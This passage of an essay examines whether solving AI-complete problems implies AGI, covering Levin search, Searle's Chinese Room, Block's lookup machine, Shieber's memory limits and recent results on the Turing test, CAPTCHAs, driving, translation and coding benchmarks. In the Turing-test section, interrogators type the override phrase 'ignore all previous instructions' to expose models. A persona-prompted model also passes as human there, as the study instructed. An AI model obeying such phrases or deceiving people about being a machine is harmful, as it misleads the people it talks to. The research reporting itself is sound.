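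There is a way around this obstacle for NP-complete problems. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs. If some fast program finds suitable values for every satisfiable formula, Levin's search gives that program a fixed share of the time, so apart from the checking, the search is slower only by a constant factor. The search can be written down today, and if P equals NP, it already finds those values in polynomial time. It is useless in practice because the constant roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the fast program.

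The same search would not work for AI problems, because it needs an exact automatic check. SAT has one, but the only exact way to check whether a translation matches the human oracle's is to ask the humans. So learning that an AI-complete problem is in P would not give anyone even a slow solver.

### Answering is only part of what AGI has to do

Suppose somebody has written a program that solves an AI-complete problem quickly. In Yampolskiy's scheme, the program takes in one string and returns another, and it doesn't change between calls. A person who joins a company spends weeks learning how the accounts work, asks colleagues about the odd entries, and remembers their explanations a year later. An AGI would also have to be able to do that kind of work.

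The usual fix is to put the whole history into the input, as the machine does for Shahaf and Amir's forgetful human. The program then answers as if it had learned from everything that happened before. The same method works for perception and action, since a computer can store camera images and instructions to a robot's motors as strings. The drawback is that the input gets longer as the history grows.

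A rough calculation shows how much computation this can take. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, counts about a million nerve fibres running from each eye and, for simplicity, treats each as either on or off. If a machine took such a reading from two eyes ten times a second, it would collect about 1.2 trillion bits in sixteen waking hours. A program whose running time is the square of the input's length would then need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ steps for its next reaction, or 15 days on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Complexity theorists would call that program efficient, but it would be far too slow to catch a ball. People keep a compact memory and update it instead of going back over their whole lives before each movement. A machine that works in the world needs some equivalent, with a limit on the time for each update, and membership in P does not guarantee such a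 limit.

How much this matters depends on what AGI has to include. Aaronson mentions stronger versions of the Turing test that add vision, touch, dancing and sport, and notes that many intelligent people would fail them. AGI in the usual sense covers only intellectual tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to dance, but not without being able to carry out a research project that takes six months and changes direction twice.

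### Is human-level intelligence general?

The definition of an AI problem also limits it to what people can solve. Yampolskiy (2021) argues that this limit is well short of AGI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By that definition, humans aren't general intelligences if some agent can learn even one task that no human can.

He offers several candidates. Existing programs can estimate a person's face from a recording of their voice, and can predict sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. LeCun proposes a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts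 of the image. François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, notes that people are good at the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. When asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn something, so Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person takes in the material for a task and showing that even a 120-year life would be too short to learn it, while a computer needs only seconds. He concludes that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence. He pictures AGI as containing every narrow AI, including the capacity to solve AI-complete problems. On this view, AGI would imply a solution to AI-complete problems, but solving them would not imply AGI.

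The argument proves less than it seems to. LeCun's scrambled nerve would also defeat many machines, such as image-recognition networks built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Chollet cites a theorem that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Yampolskiy replies that an AI can hold many algorithms and choose among them. An AGI would then have to match every specialised learner at its own speciality, and it is unclear whether anything could. Yampolskiy also compares AI with people who have no computers. People with computers can build programs that read retinas, as they already have.

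Under the more common definition of AGI, his objection does not affect the inference from AI-complete problems, but it does show that the inference guarantees little beyond the tasks humans can do. Predicting from a retinal image whether someone smokes is not an AI problem if no person can do it unaided, so a perfect solver for an AI-complete problem might be unable to do it, even though narrow programs already can.

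### What Šekrst claims

People who doubt the inference often cite Kristina Šekrst's 2020 chapter. The usual summary, that she thinks a polynomial solution to AI-complete problems "would not necessarily" amount to AGI, is a loose paraphrase and misleading in one respect.

Early in the chapter, Šekrst writes that if intelligence is computational, solving an AI-complete problem "would be equal to" solving strong AI. She defines strong AI there as a machine's human-like capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Two pages later she writes more cautiously that a solution would give "a way to claim" that we had reached strong AI, or would at least cross a significant barrier. She then uses "strong AI" in Searle's sense, and says that solving AI-complete problems by computation would certainly count as weak AI, but that whether the solutions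 amounted to real understanding would remain open to philosophical interpretation.

Her doubt is therefore about understanding. In that passage she neither argues that a machine with such a solution would lack any human ability nor mentions polynomial time. Someone who reads "strong AI" there as AGI mistakes her doubt about minds for a doubt about capabilities. The summary's claim is still defensible, because a polynomial-time program may be unusably slow or impossible to find, but she doesn't give those reasons.

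She mainly argues that strong AI may not need exact solutions. Training even a very small neural network optimally is NP-hard, she points out, yet people train large ones with methods that find a good result rather than the best one. People also solve hard problems approximately. In one experiment she describes, volunteers' routes for the travelling salesman problem were either close to the best known or far better than those of well-known approximate methods. In another, combining the routes of a group gave a better route than most individuals had found. She asks why we demand that AI outperform us when we treat human abilities as the height of intelligence.

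This is a persuasive point about what AGI requires, since a machine that made the same kinds of mistakes as a competent person, and as often, would be as capable as that person. But it weakens the argument that solving an AI-complete problem would yield AGI. That argument relies on reductions, which are designed to preserve exact answers and often don't preserve approximate ones.

Converting a solution to one problem into a solution to another can ruin an approximate answer, as two tasks about a party with 1,000 guests show. The first task is to choose as few guests as possible so that every pair of friends includes at least one chosen guest. The second is to find the largest group in which no two guests are friends. A solution to either task immediately gives a solution to the other, because the guests not chosen in the first are never friends with one another. Suppose the smallest possible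 choice is 500 guests, which leaves a group of 500 for the second task. A known fast method for the first task never chooses more than twice the minimum, but here that guarantee allows it to choose all 1,000 guests, which leaves the second group empty.

Similarly, a machine that answers 95% of typical questions correctly may make its errors in only a few subjects. If one of them is Finnish contract law, then asking the machine about a Finnish contract by copying the text after an opening question will get a wrong answer every time. An average score for one task doesn't transfer to the tasks that people convert into it. If inexact solutions are good enough for AGI, as Šekrst suggests, then solving one AI-complete problem inexactly is weaker evidence about the others than the analogy with NP-completeness implies.

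### The case for calling it AGI anyway

Defenders of the inference can avoid most of these difficulties by stipulating a machine that somebody has built, that replies about as fast as people do, and that answers any question as well as the best-qualified person would, including questions about Finnish contracts. Nearly every intellectual task can be put to it as a question. An engineer can ask for a bridge design, and a teacher can ask what to explain next to a pupil after a particular mistake. If the machine needs to learn a new subject, its owner can include the textbook with the question, and for longer projects, the notes from the day before.

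Shapiro had this kind of breadth in mind when he equated a complete language system with a complete intelligent system. Yampolskiy proposed using AI-complete problems to test whether a machine had reached human-level intelligence. Aaronson separates two questions about thinking machines, which also helps the defenders. The practical question is whether a program could do everything we take as a sign of thought, and the metaphysical one is whether we would then be right to call it conscious. He complains that people who list things no program will ever do rarely ask what they would say if one did them all. Whether a machine is AGI depends on what it can do, so the answer to the practical question is enough to decide whether the machine the defenders describe would qualify.

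The defenders are right that, for intellectual tasks, that machine would be AGI for all practical purposes, even if somebody had to read its instructions aloud to a builder or pass them to a robot. But this is because "any question" already covers nearly everything that people do with their minds. The argument doesn't extend to a narrower task just because somebody once called it AI-complete. For example, suppose a machine that describes photographs as well as any person does is shown a photograph of a card that reads "What is the capital of Peru?" It could correctly reply, without knowing the answer, that the picture shows a card with a question about Peru printed on it.

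## Would a machine that solved such a problem understand anything?

Defenders of the inference describe a machine that answers any question as well as the best-qualified person. Šekrst leaves open whether such a machine would understand the questions. Her doubt comes from Searle, who argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

### The Chinese Room

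Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, starts from programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he didn't because it held general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories.

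To test these claims, Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. Once the rules are good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

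If the argument works, it applies to every program that solves an AI-complete problem, however good or fast it is. Any program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, and a person could follow those rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

Searle had tried the argument on AI researchers, and he answers their replies in the same paper. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. The system would then have no part outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that each understands its own language. Searle thinks the two are not remotely alike,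 because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if having the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too.

This is the weakest part of Searle's case. The man would say in English that he knows no Chinese, but if asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, he would write a fluent and correct explanation. Searle treats the English answer as decisive, which his critics dispute. He accuses them of begging the question, but they can fairly accuse him of the same.

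Other critics proposed connecting the program to the world by putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that some of the symbols reaching the man could come from the camera, and some he sends out could move the robot's legs, without his knowing it. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then has the man operate water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes nor the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

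Searle accepts that machines can think. He considers brains to be machines, and he expects an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He denies only that anything could think purely because it runs the right program. But he doesn't identify which of the brain's causal powers matter for thinking, so nobody can use his view to check whether a particular computer has them.

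### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His example was an enormous table of answers, like the one that undermines Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness.

Block imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers lists all the strings in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would reply, and stores the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks a string that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. The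 machine can reply sensibly in this way for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present this machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as a decisive objection to the test. Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He holds that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he would accept that a computer was intelligent if it had general methods for learning and solving problems. He would also accept that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but thought quite differently. He objects that the lookup machine only echoes other people's intelligence, and compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against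 the other.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He replies that this doesn't matter, because his opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes it. He is right, but the size of the table matters a great deal when judging whether an actual machine could be answering from one.

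### Adding by the book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked what the book of rules in Searle's Chinese Room would have to contain. If it were a Chinese–English manual that told the man to translate each message, compose a reply in English and translate it back, he would learn Chinese by memorising it. Searle's argument requires a book that a person could memorise and follow perfectly without learning any Chinese. Levesque claims that such a book would be too large to exist.

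Nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque studies a simpler version of the Chinese room. A man who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The man uses the first number to choose the chapter and the second to choose the section, and continues this way until he finds the answer, without adding anything. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A partial table with 10²⁰ entries, about the most he thinks anyone could store, would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

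Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of the sums of any two digits and four short procedures for using it. To add 7 to 058, for example, the man looks up 7 and 8, finds 15 and writes down the 5. He looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, finds 06 and writes the 6 to the left. Then he looks up 0 and 0 and writes 0, which gives 065. He works through the whole list like this, column by column. Levesque argues that somebody who memorised this book would know how to add, since schools teach addition in much the same way.

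Between the two he places books that store more sums and use them fewer times:

| Book | Stored sums | Look-ups for twenty ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 600 |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, plus some for the carries |
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |

Levesque counts Books B, C and D as addition. Book D adds in base 100 and Book C in base ten billion, which would suit someone with an extraordinary memory. All three take the numbers apart, look up small sums and combine them, and unlike Book A, they would work for longer lists with minor changes. He concludes that any book small enough to exist that gets every sum right must contain a method we would call addition. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than addition, so he thinks that it would be even harder to fake and that Searle would understand Chinese after memorising a real book for it.

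The argument about addition is persuasive, though Levesque offers no proof that every compact method must be a form of addition. The step from addition to Chinese is much weaker. He concedes that the man who memorises Book B may not realise he is adding, and may never have heard of addition, but insists that the man knows how to add. The equivalent for Chinese is a man who writes perfect replies with no idea that any of them are about hamburgers, which is how Searle describes the man in the room. Levesque would say that this man knows Chinese, but Searle would disagree. Addition can't settle the matter, because we readily say that people know how to add once they have a general method for it. Searle had already written that an adding machine understands nothing. Levesque establishes compact competence, meaning that the person or machine has a general method and is not reciting answers.

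### How long a lookup table could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) responds directly to Block's machine and contrasts two views of intelligence. Critics of the Turing test treat intelligence like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms to get out of school. Defenders treat it like fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of perfect conversation.

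Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He relies instead on statistical evidence, as computer scientists do with interactive proofs. A machine that typed at random might produce an hour of sensible conversation by luck, but more or longer tests can make this as unlikely as we like. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the machine has a general capacity for sensible conversation. A lookup table like Block's could also provide that capacity, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If we assume that the machine is not absurdly large, a long enough test rules out such a table.

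Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, later estimated how long a conversation must be to rule out a machine that has memorized its replies. He assumes spoken English carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. He then imagines a memory that fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. It could cover about 37 seconds of conversation, and a memory with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. If signals have to cross the memory in time for the reply, the limit falls to 27 seconds. A memory with a radius of one mile, at the more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

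By the same formula, a terabyte, roughly the size of the large language models behind current chatbots, could cover less than three seconds of conversation. A chatbot that converses sensibly for several minutes on subjects the user chooses must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored conversations.

This removes one way of cheating. Shieber writes that he has answered Block's argument, but that some other argument against the test might still succeed. Block had anticipated part of the reply, pointing out that anyone who requires a machine to avoid exponential growth has already agreed with him that the internal process matters. Shieber accepts this, but argues that a conversation can reveal what he needs to know about the process.

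Block had another example that size doesn't rule out in the same way. He imagined a computer that stores the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers would type. For a longer conversation, it only has to keep solving the same equations, without exponential growth. Block thought this machine was arguably not intelligent either, because it would be calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about the questions. According to Shieber, Block later said that this claim went too far. If it did, a compact simulation of a thinker might really think, but only because of what it simulates, not because of its small size.

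### Is efficiency part of understanding?

Aaronson describes a reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that tries to connect passing the Turing test with understanding. On this reply, Searle's story leads people to imagine a simple program, something like a giant table, which wouldn't understand anything. But no such table could fit in the universe. A program compact enough to exist that still passed the test would need representations of abstract concepts, the ability to learn and reason, and much else that we expect to find in a mind.

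Aaronson finds this extremely interesting because it would give the difference between polynomial and exponential growth a role in the philosophy of mind. If two programs gave identical answers to everything, the efficient one would be sentient because it was efficient. He says he is reluctant to take a position on this. He uses the lookup table to argue against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers can't do everything that human mathematicians can. Aaronson assumes that people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, a generous limit, before deciding whether someone is conscious. A finite table could in principle hold every reply in such an exchange, so no theorem about uncomputable problems could show that a computer can't pass the test. To argue that a computer can't pass, Penrose would have to show that any program that did would be astronomically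 large or slow or, as Kalai suggests, too hard to find. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that the program would have to be that inefficient.

Aaronson makes efficiency part of a related concept, knowledge. A person who can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 may be unable to name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers carry the same information. He suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. A time limit would not exclude Block's machine, however. If the programmers arranged the stored conversations as a tree, the machine could find each reply quickly by following one branch. The definition would also need a limit on size, because the problem is the machine's memory.

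Searle could accept such a definition of knowing a language and still deny that the program understands it, since he allows the man in the room any program, including the most efficient. If understanding means having concepts that a system can combine and reason with, a compact program that talks sensibly about hamburgers probably has some understanding, because it is hard to see how else it could do so well with so little memory. But if understanding depends on the brain's particular causal powers, as Searle thinks, the program's size doesn't matter.

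The size of the task weakens the intuition Searle relies on. If a reply took a trillion steps and the man in his Chinese room did one a second, he would need about 32,000 years to write it. People who picture him with a rulebook on his lap have a much simpler process in mind, and it isn't obvious what they would say about the longer one.

### Consciousness-complete problems

The dispute so far has been about meaning, but Šekrst also raises the question of experience, such as what pain feels like. By her account, Yampolskiy proposed a separate class of "consciousness-complete", or C-complete, problems, which involve reproducing the internal states of a human mind. The human oracle for such a problem takes the same kind of input as before but only enters a new internal state instead of returning an answer. Yampolskiy suspects that consciousness will be the first C-complete problem, as he had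 argued that the Turing test is the first AI-complete one.

It is hard to see how this class could work like NP-completeness. A reduction uses the answer to one problem to solve another, and a problem with no output has no answer to use or check. To reduce feeling pain to seeing red, someone would have to show that a system in one state could be brought into the other, and we have no agreed way to detect either state in a machine. The name distinguishes doing from feeling, but proving a theorem about that distinction would require a definition of internal states that an outsider could apply.

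Šekrst illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learns every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees colours for the first time, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out. The worry about AI is that a machine could likewise know everything about pain without feeling any.

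Daniel Dennett replied that if Mary knew everything about colour vision, she would already know how her brain would react and could predict the feeling. Šekrst takes this to suggest that a neural network with enough training data might reach experience too. That doesn't follow, because Dennett's reply shows at most that Mary would not be surprised. She also has a human brain, which nobody doubts can see colours once the right light reaches her eyes. A network that could predict every human reaction to red would have Mary's knowledge, but whether it could have the experience would still be an open question. The network would also need far more information than anyone can collect, since the reply depends on Mary knowing everything about colour vision.

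### Why this is an objection to strong AI

Šekrst borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers that helps to separate understanding from capability. Chalmers's easy problems of consciousness include explaining how a system tells stimuli apart, combines information, reports its own states and controls its behaviour. The hard problem is explaining why any of this comes with experience. A machine would need most of the abilities covered by the easy problems to be AGI, but the definition of AGI does not require experience or the causal powers that Searle has in mind.

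Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he says he has no objection to weak AI. A room that did as well on every other question, and quickly enough to be useful, would be AGI even if nothing in it understood a word. Even if Searle's objection to strong AI is entirely correct, it gives no reason to expect that a machine will be unable to do any particular task.

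People often do infer, though, that a program will fail on unfamiliar questions because it doesn't really understand. This treats an answer to Aaronson's metaphysical question as an answer to his practical one. The prediction may be right for a given program, but the way to find out is to ask it unfamiliar questions. The arguments about lookup tables matter here because a program could pass a short or predictable test from memory. A longer conversation and a freer choice of questions for the judge leave less room for stored answers, so a good performance is better evidence that the machine has a general method.

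## What happened when machines took on tasks once called AI-complete?

Machines now do, in some form, six tasks that someone has called AI-complete or something close to it: the Turing test, CAPTCHAs, driving, translation, question answering and programming. The term can mean that a task requires AGI, or that people can turn a solver for it into a solver for the other AI-complete tasks. These six cases provide evidence on both claims.

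### Five minutes with a judge

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem was the Turing test, and machines have since passed the standard version. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 such games.

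The machines were three large language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Minimal instructions told a model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Persona instructions also gave it a character to play. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, where guessing would give 50%.

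| Machine | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the people it played against in both groups. It can't have done this by looking up stored conversations, since Shieber estimates that even a memory filling the universe couldn't store enough of them to last a minute. It was also a general-purpose model that wasn't built for this game.

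Even so, the result gives little support to Yampolskiy's proof, which relies on sending the machine any other problem as a message and reading the solution from its reply. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually replied in fewer than five words and had no "expansive world knowledge", so the machine could decline to translate a Finnish contract without revealing that it was a machine. Lack of knowledge was among the more reliable signs that a player was a person. Messages were also limited to 300 characters, and the median game had eight of them, for a total of at most 2,400 characters, which is more than a chess position needs but too few for most contracts.

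The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who said something bizarre, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", were the most likely to identify the human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. They also suggest that it might be harder for a machine to pass as human in longer games or with expert interrogators.

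Yampolskiy thought programming went beyond the AI problems because no human could complete the assignment "Write a program to pass Turing Test". A short script that forwards each message to GPT-4.5 with the persona instructions would now complete it for the five-minute version of the test.

### CAPTCHAs

Von Ahn and colleagues argued in 2003 that CAPTCHAs would be useful whether or not programs learned to pass them. If no program could pass one, websites would have a reliable way to tell people from machines. If someone, such as a spammer, wrote a program that could, they would have advanced AI research by solving a hard problem.

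This leaves out a third possibility, that spammers get people to solve the tests. In 2012 Yampolskiy described services that hired low-paid workers in developing countries to solve CAPTCHAs, and others that rewarded visitors with pornography for solving them. Spammers got past the tests this way without any advance in AI.

The programs that broke CAPTCHAs solved only a small AI problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network at Google to read house numbers in photographs (*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, 2013). The same kind of network read the hardest distorted text in Google's reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. Von Ahn and colleagues were right that solving this problem would be useful, since Google used the network to read close to 100 million house numbers, but the network could only read short strings of characters.

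Websites then moved to pictures and asked visitors to click on every square with a bus or a traffic light. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) further trained an existing image-recognition network on about 14,000 labelled pictures. It solved every challenge they gave it, compared with 68–71% in earlier attempts, and needed about as many rounds as people did. They also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to distinguish people from bots, so part of the test wasn't an AI problem.

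A network that finds buses in picture CAPTCHAs can't explain why a bus has stopped, and nobody knows how to make it translate. This would refute both readings of "AI-complete" if picture CAPTCHAs were AI-complete, but no one has shown that they are. Von Ahn and colleagues claimed only that experts agreed the problems behind their tests were hard. Such agreement is good evidence about the methods of the day, but it turned out to be poor evidence about whether the eventual solution would need general intelligence.

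### Driving

In a 2022 TED interview, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells driver-assistance software, argued that full self-driving requires solving AI for the real world because roads are designed for human eyes and brains. *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems*, a 2024 editorial by Groppe and Jain, listed self-driving cars as narrow AI.

The evidence so far mostly favours Groppe and Jain. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver but do nothing else. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

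On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Waymo's cars are much safer than people on average, but they still fail in a few situations that people find easy, such as understanding why police cars are blocking a road. Mallery described the same weakness in the expert systems of the 1980s, though Waymo's cars fail far less often. The cars can request advice from remote staff when they cannot interpret a scene, so in Shahaf and Amir's accounting, humans still do a small share of the driving.

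How much we can conclude from this about AI-completeness depends on what counts as driving. Carrying passengers safely around a city evidently doesn't require AGI. Handling everything that could happen on a road, from a flood to a police officer's improvised hand signals, may come closer to requiring it, and no company has built a car that can do that.

### Translation

Translation is the best case for the old view. Yampolskiy listed it in 2012 as a strong candidate for AI-completeness, and Groppe and Jain made it their main example. They argued that a translator must process two languages, reason, understand context and have social intelligence, so no task-specific algorithm could match a person. They wrote that systems at the time could solve only restricted versions of AI-complete problems, and without common sense.

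In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that a system built only for translation had matched professionals on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, then showed raters either single sentences or whole documents. Raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents. Many of the remaining errors were therefore noticeable only in the context of the full text, such as a name translated in two different ways.

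By 2024 the view was already going out of date. General language models, which take in a whole document at once, had started to beat systems built for translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of system on eleven language pairs, using professional annotators to mark the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, came first on most of the pairs. In the paper's subtitle, Kocmi and colleagues still warned that machine translation was "not solved yet".

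Groppe and Jain were unsure how to classify such models. They listed chatbots under narrow AI but described GPT-3 as too advanced for that category and GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI.

### Question answering

Yampolskiy classifies question answering as AI-complete if the questions can be about anything and refer back to earlier ones. The usual tests are much narrower. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) uses 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with free use of the web, and GPT-4 got 39%. Two years later Google's Gemini 3 Pro, another general model, scored 91.9% on the hardest subset.

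Models still do poorly on some questions that have no answer key. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can answer a question like "Design an evaluation that METR could use", so the human oracle can too. General models now beat specialists on many exams, but they haven't solved question answering in the sense that Yampolskiy's proof needs.

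METR's result probably has to do with how models learn. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution, and badly where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. Levin's search for fast programs also depends on a computer being able to check solutions.

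### Programming

Yampolskiy called programming AI-hard and wrote in 2012 that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. The most widely cited measure of progress since then is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

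As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Human time serves as a measure of difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

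In early 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to two hours, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours. In coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The individual estimates are rough. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66.

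Yampolskiy's definition, however, also covers unstated requirements, whereas METR's tasks state what counts as success so that a computer can score them. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Company data show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents working on the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that benchmark charts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap between forecasts and reality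 is growing.

Naam is right about the gap, since agents at OpenAI fail more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. But part of the gap exists because the two measures define an hour differently. METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the code would finish sooner. Whatever the right level is, OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

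### Why some tasks improved together

| Task | Label | What did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | AI-complete (Yampolskiy) | general model playing a character | passed the five-minute version |
| CAPTCHAs | hard AI problem (von Ahn and colleagues) | narrow image networks | solved every picture challenge in a 2024 test |
| Driving | needs "real-world AI" (Musk) | narrow system | 82% fewer injury crashes, barred from California's freeways |
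| Translation | AI-complete (Groppe and Jain) | narrow systems, then general models | general model best on most of eleven language pairs |
| Question answering | AI-complete (Yampolskiy) | general models | above experts on science exams, weak on judgement |
| Programming | AI-hard (Yampolskiy) | general models | half of checkable tasks of up to 27 hours |

CAPTCHAs and driving count against both readings of "AI-complete." Narrow systems did these tasks, at least in a restricted form, and neither the image networks that solved CAPTCHAs nor Waymo's driving software provided a way to translate languages.

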